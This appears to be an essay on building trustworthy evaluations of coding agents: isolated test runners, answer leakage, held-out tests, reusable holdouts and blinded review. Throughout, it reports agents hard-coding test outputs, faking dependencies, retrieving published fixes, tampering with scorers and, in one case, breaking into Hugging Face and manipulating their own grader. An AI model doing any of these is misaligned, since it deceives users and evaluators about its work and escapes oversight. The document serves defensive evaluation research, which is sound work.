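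6. Have a program outside both environments collect the result and store it, with hashes of the patch and the tests, where the agent cannot write.
7. Throughout the attempt, log commands, file access and network requests from outside the workspace.

Before relying on the runner, the project should check that it accepts a known correct solution and rejects an empty patch. Dan and colleagues confirmed both for all 642 tasks in their revised benchmark.

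Leaving secrets out of the workspace is simpler than forbidding access to them. *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026) notes that agents can generally read anything copied into a container during its build, so the tests should be added just before they run. It recommends otherwise giving the agent free use of the workspace, because navigating file permissions wastes time and makes tasks hard for uninteresting reasons. Leftover copies are easy to miss. In *Maco-RL* (2026), agents recovered missing code from old build folders and duplicate source folders, which the researchers then removed.

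The second environment matters because tests depend on more than the test files. The benchmark's original runner scored each agent's work in the agent's own workspace, and it restored the test files but not the tools and components around them. When Dan and colleagues blocked network access, some agents could not download a needed component and made a fake one outside the patch. Gemini 3.8 Flash did this in three tasks, and Claude Opus 5 and Inkling also did it. All of these attempts passed in the agent's workspace and failed in the clean environment. A stand-in component can be a reasonable stopgap while an agent works, but a pass that depends on it is of no use to the user.

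Restoring the original files also protects agents that don't cheat. In one task, every correct solution had to update an example settings file that the hidden tests also changed. The old runner could not combine the two sets of changes, so it marked correct solutions as failures. Such conflicts affected 44 runs by Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 under the old runner and none under the new one.

The result and the checks for tampering need the same protection as the tests. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained teams of agents in 147 simulated work environments and found a scoring program that read its result from a file the agents could write to. They now assume that nothing inside the workspace is trustworthy, including the tools for detecting changes. A server outside the workspace compares the protected files with a record made at the start, and repeats the comparison after scoring.

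Such checks can go wrong too. Zarov and colleagues had to fix problems in 23 of the environments, such as checks that blocked honest work or scoring programs that hid results. They recommend measuring how a check behaves on real attempts and repeating it before letting it block anything.

A trusted runner still has to run the agent's code. If the patch contains a fake library or code that recognises a visible test, a clean environment will reproduce the false pass. Dan and colleagues therefore inspect patches for signs of forgery, such as large new folders that imitate an outside library. Detecting code written for the visible tests requires held-out tests with different inputs.

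### Answers in project history and on the internet

Many coding benchmarks use old bugs from open-source projects, and the fixes are usually public. A copy of the project may contain its version history, including the commit that fixed the bug. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) reports that the official SWE-bench containers had such commits in them, and that a Qwen model learned to look for them during training. Even with the history removed, an agent with internet access can find the fix online.

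Cursor, a company that sells AI coding tools, measured how often this happens on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark that Dan and colleagues later revised. In Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, an AI auditor read the records of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. The auditor was sensibly blinded to which attempts had passed, but Jain reports no check of its accuracy against human reviewers. It concluded that the agent had retrieved the fix in 63 per cent of successful attempts. Across all attempts, 57 per cent involved finding the fix online and 9 per cent involved finding it in the project's history.

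Cursor then reran the benchmark with the history removed and internet access limited to a few sites that supply software packages. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1 to 73.0 per cent.

That is a much smaller fall than the 63 per cent figure might suggest. If the model could have solved none of the tasks whose fixes it retrieved, its score would have dropped to about 32 per cent (0.37 × 87.1). So it could probably have solved most of those tasks without help. The retrieval rate measures how many passes lack evidence of skill, but the fall in the score is a better estimate of how many were undeserved. Some of the fall could come from chance variation between runs, or from restrictions that hindered honest work.

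Cursor sells a competing coding model, Composer 2.5, so it has a reason to show that a rival's score is inflated. But Composer's own score fell further, from 74.7 to 54.0 per cent, and Jain says Cursor does not consider the higher figure reliable. Cursor also has a private benchmark to promote, and the audit supports the case for such benchmarks. Cursor itself measured the 87.1 per cent score for Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported 69.2 per cent at launch, according to the website TerminalFeed, although the two set-ups may have differed.

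Dan and colleagues report that an unnamed frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub in 351 of the tasks it solved. When they blocked GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks. The other 114 are about 16 per cent of the benchmark's 731 tasks, close to the 14-point fall that Cursor found.

A separate revision of the benchmark, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* (2026), blocked code-hosting sites and hid test material. Dan and colleagues report that 186 of one model's passes became failures and 15 failures became passes. If the model attempted all 731 tasks, its pass rate fell by about 23 percentage points. The 15 new passes suggest that chance also explains some of the 186 new failures. Still, results changed in the same direction in all three comparisons, and together they make it unlikely that Cursor's commercial interests produced its result.

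The size of the effect varies a lot between models and set-ups. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in only 5 per cent of Dan and colleagues' runs. Jain found that agents tried to retrieve answers more often when told to keep working without stopping. Cursor also used older containers, made before SWE-bench removed the later history, so its 9 per cent figure for history searches may not apply to current containers.

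A leak raises an agent's score only if the agent can make good use of it. In *SWE-Master* (2026), allowing a model to use the project's version-control commands slightly lowered its score, apparently because it was bad at finding answers with them. But *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that explicit instructions about those commands raised the scores of all four Qwen models tested.

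This variation can distort comparisons between agents. On another benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, Jain gives the following scores for two Claude models at their highest effort setting:

| Model | Ordinary access (%) | Restricted access (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 91.2 | 82.0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 76.3 | 76.1 |
| Difference | 14.8 | 6.0 |

More than half of the newer model's apparent lead disappeared. The leak had caused differential misclassification by helping one model far more than the other.

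Agents that lose one source of answers may turn to another. After Zarov and colleagues removed the later history from one group of tasks, agents fetched the project or its fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the rest. Blocking the internet completely is safest, but if a task requires downloading software, a program outside the workspace can allow particular sites and refuse everything else. Evaluators should check the list of allowed sites against each task, because an allowed site may carry a later version of the same code.

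Looking up an answer is not always cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, counts a solution as cheating if it violates the evaluator's intent, even if the agent broke no stated rule. A developer who wants a bug fixed may be glad that the agent found an existing fix, while someone comparing agents' problem-solving ability would learn little from it. A company that asks for a new feature usually has no published solution for the agent to find, but it still needs to keep its held-out tests and expected outputs out of old project versions, shared storage and anywhere else the agent can reach.

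Isolation may not hold against the most capable agents. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking an internal safety test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside researchers who investigated. She said that after finding the answers, the agents turned to understanding and manipulating the system that would score them. Cotra calls relying on secure test environments alone a "losing battle", because agents will keep getting better at finding holes in them. A successful break-in might look like an ordinary pass in the results, so someone should read the access logs even when the score looks normal.

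## Designing held-out tests and limiting what they reveal

Hiding tests from an agent achieves little if the tests are badly chosen. A held-out test should require only what the specification requires, or it will fail correct code. It should also check something the visible tests do not, or it will pass every program they pass.

Under criterion 3 in the customer importer example, records without an email address are never duplicates. A visible test might import one customer without an address. A held-out test could import two such customers from the same file and check that both reach the database. A program that includes blanks in its list of addresses already seen would pass the visible test and fail the held-out one. The held-out test is fair because its expected result follows from the criterion. A test that required the importer to print the skipped addresses would be unfair, because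 printing them isn't part of any criterion.

### Testing features together

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applied this principle to 30 programming tasks. The smallest needs about 1,500 lines of code and the largest, an operating system kernel, needs about 110,000. Each task has a specification, visible tests, held-out tests and a reference program that passes both sets of tests.

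One task is to build a database that answers queries in SQL, the standard database language. Each visible test checks a single feature, such as joining two tables, grouping rows or filtering the groups. The held-out tests combine these features. For example, one query might join employees to their departments, group them by department and keep only some of the groups. Agents often wrote separate code for each feature, and the grouping code couldn't find the columns the join had added. One such program passed all the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones.

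Zhao and colleagues measure this difference as

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate.

Visible pass rates were close to 100 per cent in most settings, so they were little help in identifying which programs worked. The largest gap was 21 percentage points on tasks whose reference program had under 10,000 lines, and 100 points on tasks with over 25,000. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, grew by 27 points with each tenfold increase in the reference program's size according to the paper's main text, or 28 according to its abstract.

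Size is only a rough guide, though, since it accounted for about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21). Some small programs have features that interact in awkward ways, and some large ones divide neatly into parts. Individual gaps can also be imprecise. The SQL task, for example, has only 11 held-out tests, each worth about nine points. The agents used models such as GPT-5.2-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, so current models may have smaller gaps.

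### Gaming or ordinary incompetence

Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", and cheating can produce one. One agent, asked to write a C compiler, instead stored the expected outputs of the visible tests in a 2,900-line table. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The same run had earlier produced a genuine compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out ones. The search program chose between attempts using only the visible scores, so it picked the table.

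But an imperfect program written without any gaming will also have a gap, because tests that combine features are harder to pass. Suppose each of four features works on 95 per cent of inputs, independently of the others. Tests of single features will pass 95 per cent of the time, and tests that need all four will pass 0.95⁴ ≈ 81 per cent of the time, a gap of about 14 points.

Several of the SpecBench results suggest that incompetence explains much of the gap. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although they scored about as well on the visible tests. When Zhao and colleagues classified the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and many features that did not work together. They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. The compiler had a gap of 14.5 points, nearly all because it accepted invalid programs. A different test suite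 had guided its development, so fitting the code to SpecBench's visible tests cannot explain the gap. Zhao and colleagues still count the gap as reward hacking, because the suite that guided development contained only valid programs.

A useful control would give the same agent the specification without any visible tests. If it did equally badly on the held-out tests, the visible tests could not have caused the poor results. The paper's closest experiment added tests of combined features to the visible set. The gap fell from 35 to 9 points on the SQL task, grew by 25 points on the C compiler and barely changed on several others. The agents could apparently build a better database once the visible tests covered combined features, but they probably lacked the ability to do better on some of the other tasks.

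A reviewer can decide whether to accept a program without knowing whether the agent cheated, since a database that fails on joined tables is useless either way, but has to read the code before accusing the agent of cheating. In both cases, the held-out pass rate should appear alongside the gap between the visible and held-out pass rates, because a program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

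### Why held-out tests added little in EvilGenie

Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2026) found in *EvilGenie* that held-out tests detected little cheating that an LLM judge reading the solution had not already caught. They gave agents 154 hard programming-contest problems in a workspace where the agents could edit the visible tests and the testing script. For each problem, they held back a random 30 per cent of the tests, up to ten.

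Across three commercial agents, 14 solutions passed every visible test but failed a held-out one. Seven of these were reward hacks, and three were heuristics, which work for many inputs without solving the general problem. The other four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests did not catch every faulty program, since three more heuristic solutions, all from Claude Code, passed both sets of tests.

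On the problems whose tests were sound, a GPT-5 judge raised one false alarm and missed no known cheating. This is a good result, but it rests on few cases. People mainly checked solutions that one of the methods had flagged, so they could have missed cheating that no method flagged.

The difference from SpecBench is probably due mainly to how each group made its held-out tests. A random sample from a pool of tests has the same blind spots as the rest of the pool. It is good at catching memorised answers, and on the problems with sound tests no hard-coded solution passed the held-out set. It is much worse at catching a program that is nearly right. A heuristic that fails on 5 per cent of the inputs in the pool will pass ten held-out tests about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). Zhao and colleagues instead wrote held-out tests that differed in kind from the visible ones.

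The size of the programs may matter too. A judge can read an entire contest solution, but would find it harder to spot a missing connection in a 30,000-line database.

A project can use both kinds of held-out test. For each visible test, the owner can hold back a twin that checks the same behaviour with different inputs. The owner can also hold back tests that combine several criteria. A program that fails the twins has probably been fitted to the visible tests. If it passes the twins but fails the combined tests, its parts work separately but not together.

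### Held-out tests that reject correct work

In 2026, OpenAI audited the tests of SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. The developers of the original projects wrote these tests to check their own solutions and had no reason to make the tests accept every other correct solution.

| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks in the benchmark | 500 | 731 |
| Tasks reviewed closely | 138 | 286 |
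| Tasks judged faulty | 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Share of the whole benchmark (%) | at least 16 | 27 or 34 |

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. They found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks. In 35.5 per cent, the tests enforced a particular way of writing the solution. One test file imported a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentioned, so any solution without a function of that name failed. In another 18.8 per cent, the tests checked for functionality beyond the task description. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that repaired three faults.

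The 59.4 per cent applies only to tasks that a strong model often failed, and faulty tests are likely to be concentrated in those tasks. The 82 faulty tasks still make up 16 per cent of the full benchmark, and the 362 tasks that nobody reviewed may contain more. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a guide from a research group that runs the benchmark, gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 per cent, which now looks too low.

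OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that as well. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a separate group of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30 per cent of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too weak rather than too strict, and let incomplete work pass. The engineers identified this as the main fault in 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, and the AI-assisted review did so in 4.1 per cent.

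Faulty tests lower the scores of OpenAI's own models, so the company has some interest in finding them, but outside work supports its conclusion. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) had two language models from different companies compare each task's specification with its tests. Both models judged the tests too strict in 23 per cent of SWE-bench Verified tasks and 35 per cent of SWE-bench Pro tasks. On tasks with known answers, the two models together caught 89 per cent of overly strict tests and wrongly flagged 4 per cent of sound ones.

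Overly strict tests can also favour one agent over another, which is called differential misclassification. One task's tests required a setting called "edit_only", which the description did not ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled the setting from a later version of the software and guessed that the hidden tests would check for it. A model that had never seen that version could have written an equally good solution and failed.

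### Checking the tests with several correct solutions

Running the reference solution doesn't reveal an overly strict test, because the reference contains whatever details the test demands. The owner needs other correct solutions. Aggarwal and Hu imagine several competent developers who have read the specification but not the tests or the original fix, and ask whether every correct solution they write would pass. A project can try this directly before the agent starts:

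1. Ask several programmers, or models from different companies, to solve the task from the specification alone.
2. Have someone who doesn't know the test results judge each solution against the criteria.
3. Run the held-out tests on the solutions judged correct. Whenever a test rejects one, look for the criterion that the solution breaks. If there isn't one, loosen the test or add the missing requirement to the specification.
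4. Run the revised tests on solutions known to be wrong, and confirm that they still fail.

Checking a test against only two or three correct solutions will miss many faults in the test. If a test wrongly rejects 30 per cent of correct solutions, three independent correct solutions will all pass it 34 per cent of the time (0.7³). Eight will all pass it 6 per cent of the time. Solutions from similar models may make the same choices, so they provide less information than the same number of independent solutions.

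The fourth step is necessary because loosening a test can let faulty work through. Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests they had flagged in SWE-bench Verified, then rescored 2,186 patches that had failed the original versions, and 61 per cent passed. They also made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29 per cent of the patches that had failed those tests then passed. Most of these passes came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported fault but missed a related case, so the original test had correctly rejected them. The 61 per cent is therefore an upper limit on the share of the 2,186 patches that were correct.

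Making tests stricter carries the opposite risk of rejecting correct solutions. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens benchmark tests by creating plausible but wrong solutions and writing tests that reject them. The SWE-ABS researchers used the reference solution to generate the tests. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026), they found new tests tied to details of that solution in 53 of 500 tasks and had to revise or remove them. Writing tests from the specification alone makes this mistake less likely.

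### How repeated scoring uncovers a hidden set

Even a well-designed held-out set becomes less reliable each time someone acts on its results. Choosing the highest score is enough to cause a problem. Suppose that an agent produces 20 independent versions of a program, all equally good, and each has a 70 per cent chance of solving any given task. On a hidden set of 100 tasks, the standard deviation of a version's score is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or 4.6 percentage points. The highest of 20 normally distributed values lies on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected gain from picking the best version is

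1.87 × 4.6 = 8.6 points.

An exact calculation gives 8.3. The chosen version will appear to solve about 78 or 79 per cent of tasks, but it will solve 70 per cent of new tasks, like the others. The apparent gain would be half as large with 400 tasks, and it would also be smaller if the versions tended to fail the same tasks, as versions from one agent often do.

This kind of luck also affects research on agents. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026), agents worked on machine learning problems and chose among independent attempts using their own validation scores. Their choices ranked 6.8 percentile points below the attempts that did best on the real test. Part of that gap is due to poor choices, and part is due to luck in the attempts that did best.

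Feedback from hidden tests does more damage when the agent can change its program in response. An error message such as "expected 2 rows, found 3" reveals the answer to a hidden test. Even the number of tests passed can reveal a lot, through a process that looks just like ordinary debugging. If an agent changes how the importer handles blank addresses and the number rises by one, it learns that a hidden test covers blank addresses and which result that test expects.

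Reusing a held-out test can inflate scores even when nobody cheats. In *Guilt Free Data Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues describe an experiment in which an analyst tried to predict random labels from 10,000 random attributes. Because the labels were random, no method could be expected to exceed 50 per cent accuracy on new data. The analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the training data and the holdout data, the machine learning equivalent of a held-out test set. After combining 500 of them, the analyst measured over 63 per cent accuracy on the same holdout data, because each attribute had matched the labels slightly by chance and combining them added up the small matches.

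Reusing held-out data often does less harm in practice. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) let Claude agents develop machine learning models using repeated scores from a validation set. The scores stayed close to those on untouched data for all eight datasets, even after up to several hundred rounds. When the researchers gave agents direct access to the validation examples and told them to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models did over 10 per cent better on the validation set than on untouched data. But most of these validation sets had at least 5,000 examples. A software project may have only a few dozen hidden tests, and an agent could plausibly work out what each one checks.

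### The reusable holdout

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to answer many questions about a holdout set while revealing very little of it. Translated to coding, the visible tests take the place of the training data. Before any scoring, the owner sets a threshold, say 4 percentage points, and a budget, say five. For each version of the program, the runner then does the following:

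1. It calculates the pass rates on the visible and held-out tests.
2. If the rates differ by less than the threshold, it returns the visible rate. The agent learns only that the two are close.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the held-out rate plus a small random error, and takes one from the budget.
4. When the budget reaches zero, it stops answering.

The threshold also varies slightly at random, so an agent can't find the exact held-out rate by probing around it. For example, a program that passes 98 per cent of visible tests and 96 per cent of held-out ones gets the answer "98". If it passed only 71 per cent of the held-out tests, the answer might be "72", and the query would use up part of the budget. In the experiment with random labels, this method reported accuracies within about 4 points of the true values.

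Dwork and colleagues proved that the number of answers that don't use up the budget can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, while the number that do can grow only roughly with the square of its size. In *The reusable holdout*, Hardt (2015) presents the method as an alternative to fixing every analysis in advance, which he considers too restrictive for most data analysis.

The method works best when the holdout set is large and resembles the training data, but many coding projects meet neither condition. If the held-out tests combine features as SpecBench's do, even a program that doesn't game the visible tests may have a gap well above 4 points, in which case every request will use up some of the budget. The proof also assumes that the holdout set is a random sample, but people usually write software tests by hand. With 100 tests and a true pass rate of 70 per cent, chance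 alone typically moves the score by about 4.6 points, which is more than the threshold in this example.

A simpler option is to tell the agent only whether each version beats its previous best. Bertran and colleagues found that agents with this one-bit feedback did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The feedback also limits how much an agent can learn about the test. With 50 submissions and seven improvements, there are about 14 million possible sequences of answers, few enough to calculate how much luck could have raised the score. For 5,000 examples, the margin of error at the seventh improvement is 4.7 points. For 100 examples, the same formula gives 33 points, which is too wide to provide a useful guarantee for a small test suite.

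### Interim looks at trial data

Researchers running clinical trials face a similar problem when they check the results before the end. If a treatment does nothing and they test for a benefit five times at evenly spaced looks, each at the 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false positive is about 14 per cent. They therefore plan the looks in advance and require stronger evidence at each. One common rule for five looks requires a p-value below about 0.016 every time. The data monitoring committee sees the figures, while the investigators usually learn only whether the trial will continue, which is close to one-bit feedback.

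A coding agent rewrites its program after each score, possibly to suit the hidden tests, so raising the pass mark would not solve the problem. A stricter p-value is enough in an ordinary trial with interim looks because the drug stays the same throughout. The safest approach for a small project is to split the hidden tests into two sets. The agent can submit to the first set a fixed number of times, perhaps five, and learns only whether each version passed. The owner then chooses a version and runs the second set on it once.

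If that version fails, the owner can safely tell the developers why. The failed test then becomes a visible test. The owner needs a new second set before the next final check, because the developers will have acted on a result from the old one.

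## Blinding the people and models who review the code

Held-out tests can't check some things that matter to a project, such as whether the next developer can follow the code. People or LLM judges have to assess those things, and what they know about a submission can bias them, just as knowing the treatment biased the unblinded neurologists in the Canadian trial. Code reviewers are hard to blind because some of the information that could bias them also helps them find faults.

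### What to remove, delay or keep

Reviewers always need the acceptance criteria, the code and enough of the surrounding project to understand it. Other information needs more care.

| Information | What to do | What reviewers lose |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the author or model | Remove it | Knowledge of that author's usual mistakes |
| Whether a human or an AI wrote the code | Remove it | A reason to look for faults typical of agents |
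| The agent's explanation | Delay it until after a first verdict | Reasons for unusual design choices, and false statements that might expose a problem |
| The agent's claim that the tests pass | Remove it, and show the trusted runner's result after the first verdict | Early warning that the code doesn't work |
| Earlier reviewers' verdicts | Delay them until after a first verdict | Faults that others have already found |

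Hiding the code's origin matters most when a project compares agents with each other or with people. A developer reviewing a single patch that they know an agent wrote can't be blinded to its origin, but the other precautions still apply. Blinded reviewers can still look for test tampering if the project instructs them to check every submission for it.

To delay an explanation, the project first gives the reviewer only the criteria and the code. The reviewer records a verdict with reasons, then reads the explanation and may change the verdict, again with reasons. The project keeps both verdicts. If reviewers often switch from "reject" to "accept" and those submissions then fail the held-out tests, the explanations are misleading the reviewers.

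Removing explanations completely would discard useful evidence. *Software Delegation Contracts* (Schmalbach, 2026) describes an agent that reported fixing four failing tests when only two had been failing. Two of the three model reviewers noticed the error and marked down the agent's evidence. The patch was correct, but in other cases such an error could be the only sign that an agent never ran the tests it described.

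### Passing tests and persuasive explanations

A passing result can make reviewers less careful. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, used a test program that code could cheat, for instance by shutting it down before it recorded a failure. A separate model, the verifier, then accepted or rejected each submission. Most verifiers accepted more cheating code when they could see that it had passed. Strict verifiers that accepted almost no cheating code also rejected some genuine solutions.

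Even a trusted runner's result says nothing about faults that the tests don't cover, which are the faults a reviewer is there to find.

Explanations can also appear inside the code. In another experiment by Hu and colleagues, agents built on Gemini 3.1 Pro passed code along a chain, each using the previous agent's work as an example. On hard tasks, comments justifying the cheating became more common and more persuasive along the chain. Withholding an agent's final report would not remove these comments. A project could strip comments for the first reading, but comments are part of code quality, so the reviewer would need to see them before judging it.

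Zhong and colleagues used ImpossibleBench, where nearly every pass is a known violation, to measure how often LLM judges notice cheating. They collected 193 records of agents passing the short problems and 2,371 of agents passing the SWE-bench tasks. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 the same instructions to look for cheating in the records.

The judges caught 86 to 89 per cent of the cheating on the short problems. On the SWE-bench tasks, Sonnet 4 caught 42 to 50 per cent and Opus 4 caught 57 to 65 per cent. The researchers also read some of the records the judges had flagged from ordinary tasks, and most did contain cheating, so false alarms were probably less of a problem than missed cases.

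One missed case came from Django, a widely used framework for building websites. The task was to replace two outdated database settings, "db" and "passwd", with "database" and "password". The altered test required the program to use the old "db" value when both names were present. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as backward compatibility, which keeps older programs working. Opus 4 accepted this justification because the code supported both names. Supporting both was reasonable, but preferring the old name was the opposite of what the task required.

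The explanations may not be the cause of the low detection rates on larger tasks, because those tasks also involve more code and longer records, and Zhong and colleagues did not test the judges with the explanations removed. They did expect excuses to be a problem, so when they had Opus 4 sort the violations by method, they told it that every record was a successful cheat to make it less likely to accept one as legitimate. Showing a judge the same submissions with and without their explanations would measure the effect directly.

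### METR's study of project maintainers

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, published the most informative blinded review of agent-written code in March 2026. It recruited four active maintainers, the people who decide which changes a project accepts, to review 296 AI patches covering 95 tasks. Two worked on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest, all open-source projects that supply tasks for SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, ranging from an early version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the scores are now out of date.

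The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had accepted years earlier. They knew people had written some of the patches but not which ones. They worked in private copies of the projects on GitHub, restored to their state at the time of each task. For each patch, they either accepted it or requested changes. They could not run the usual automatic checks, so METR told them the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them not to penalise patches for lacking new tests, because the agents had no instructions to write any.

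The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of the human patches, although the projects had accepted all of them. Without this baseline, a reader might blame the agents for every rejected AI patch. The maintainers rated about 85 per cent of all human patches as at least 80 per cent of the way to acceptable, so most of the rejected human patches were nearly good enough.

METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model with an acceptance rate of 34 per cent would get an adjusted score of 50. Patches that had failed the automated tests counted as rejections. On average, the models' automated scores were 34.9 percentage points above their acceptance rates before the adjustment and 24.2 points above them afterwards. Together, these two figures imply an average automated score of about 58 per cent and an average acceptance rate of about 23 per cent:

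58 − (23 ÷ 0.68) ≈ 24.

The 68 per cent baseline is uncertain, and METR's intervals do not include that uncertainty. With only 47 human patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 80 per cent, which would put the adjusted gap between about 15 and 29 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. The finding that automated scores were well above the maintainers' acceptance rates is therefore more reliable than the 24-point figure.

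The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's conventions. They rejected others because they thought the patch broke other code or did not fix the reported fault, even though it had passed the tests. The comparison with people is not entirely fair, because the agents had one attempt while human developers usually revise their work after feedback. METR does not interpret the gap as a limit on what the models could do.

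The blinding was imperfect, and METR does not claim that it stopped maintainers from working out who had written a patch. They may have remembered the human patches, which were already part of their projects, or recognised an agent's style. Going easier on patches they remembered would have made the baseline too high, and being harder on patches that looked AI-written would have made the models' acceptance rates too low, so either would exaggerate the gap. Telling the maintainers that every patch had passed tests could have narrowed the gap by making them less likely to look for faults in the AI patches.

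A maintainer might see several patches for the same task, so earlier verdicts could also have influenced later ones. METR spread these patches over separate rounds and found that a patch's chance of acceptance rose by 1.6 percentage points per round, with a standard error of 3.7. This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a moderate effect that builds up over several rounds.

Every maintainer was blinded, so the study can't show how much difference blinding made. To find out, METR would have needed a second group of maintainers to review the same patches while being shown where each one came from.

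### Judges that review their own model's work

An LLM judge may favour code from its own model, either because it recognises the style or because it makes the same mistakes and so overlooks them. It may also judge identical work differently depending on who supposedly wrote it. A 2026 post on the blog of Quilt, a software company, says that LLM judges favour their own output and that a model flags a mistaken claim far more often when the same text is relabelled as another author's work. The post gives no figures for either effect, so it is a reason to take precautions but doesn't show how large the bias is.

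*One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) found no sign that a model was lenient towards its own work, although the study was not designed to test for this. It audited commercial software that writes medical notes from consultations. Claude Opus 5 proposed possible errors in the notes, then it and GPT-5.5 separately tried to refute each one. Opus 5 rejected 90.6 per cent of these proposals and GPT-5.5 rejected 81.3 per cent. GPT-5.4 settled the disagreements. It agreed with Opus 5 in 531 cases and with GPT-5.5, which comes from the same developer as GPT-5.4, in 281.

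However, Opus 5 may be a strict judge of everything and still be a little less strict with its own work. GPT-5.5 proposed no errors, so the study could not compare how each model treated the other's proposals. To separate strictness from favouritism, two judges need to review code from both of their models. The code should all be faulty according to the held-out tests, because a judge that prefers its own model's code may be right if that code is better. Here is an invented example:

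| Judge | Faulty code by model A accepted | Faulty code by model B accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Model B | 22 of 100 | 24 of 100 |

Judge A accepts 10 points more of its own model's faulty code than of model B's. Judge B accepts 2 points less of model A's than of its own. The combined favouritism of the two judges is

(30 − 20) − (22 − 24) = 12 points.

The subtraction cancels any difference in how strict the judges are and any tendency for one model's faults to be harder to spot. But with 100 submissions in each cell, the margin of error is about 17 points, so this result could easily be due to chance. With 400, the margin would be about 8 points.

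The effect of attribution is simpler to test. The project sends the same patch to two fresh sessions of the same judge and changes only the author's name. If the verdicts differ consistently over many patches, the name is affecting them. Human reviewers would remember the patch, so each should see it only once, with a name chosen at random.

Using a judge from a different developer is an easy precaution, but it doesn't guarantee independence, because different companies' models may be trained on much of the same material. The judge should also run in a new session, so that it has no access to the conversation in which the code was written.

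### Preparing a blinded review packet

*Everything but the Software* (Servera Bondroit and Cabezas Martin, 2026) compared five ways of running coding agents, using 626 review packets prepared for an LLM judge. Each packet, which was all the judge would see about one submission, contained the requirements, a scoring guide and a record of what the program did when it ran. The packets had random identifiers and were shuffled. They left out the original run numbers, the source code, the agents' conversations, and any notes about which of the five methods had produced the program.

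Fox and colleagues used a program to enforce blinding when an independent clinician assessed a sample of the errors their models had reported. The program built the clinician's files and stopped if it found a product name, an identifier or any wording that revealed an earlier verdict. It also checked that the items' formatting was identical with the text removed, because differences in layout could also have compromised the blinding.

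The following procedure combines these methods with some additional precautions for code.

1. Someone who will not review the code takes each patch from the trusted runner and keeps the private list that links patches to authors.
2. That person removes commit messages, author names, dates, tool signatures and leftover debugging files. Leftover files may count against a submission, so the preparer records them separately.
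3. Every packet gets the same task description, criteria, questions and layout, along with the parts of the project that the change affects.
4. Each packet gets a random code. Every reviewer receives the packets in a different random order, with different codes.
5. A program searches the packets for names, original identifiers and earlier verdicts, and refuses to release them if it finds any. Some matches will be legitimate, such as a company's name in code that uses its service, and the preparer approves those individually.
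6. The preparer mixes in some submissions that are known to be correct and some with known faults.
7. An LLM judge receives one packet per session, with no internet access and an instruction to treat everything in the submission as material to assess, never as instructions to follow.
8. The reviewer records a first verdict, sees the test results and the explanation, and records a final verdict. The preparer reveals the authors only after all the verdicts are in.

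The questions need to be identical because small changes in wording can have large effects. When Fox and colleagues replaced a strict instruction with a lenient one, the share of reported errors that Opus 5 upheld on the same evidence rose from 9.3 to 79.0 per cent.

The known faults in step 6 test whether reviewers will reject anything. Fox and colleagues' independent clinician judged all 16 items to be genuine errors, including four that the models had rejected. In an earlier session, a physician who co-authored the study had accepted 29 of 30. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell whether nearly all the items were genuine or whether clinicians tend to agree when asked to check a reported error. Deliberately fake items would have helped distinguish these possibilities, but the study included none.

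Step 7 prevents a problem that occurred in Schmalbach's experiment, where each model reviewer assessed eight submissions together. One reviewer criticised a submission for a detail that belonged to a different task.

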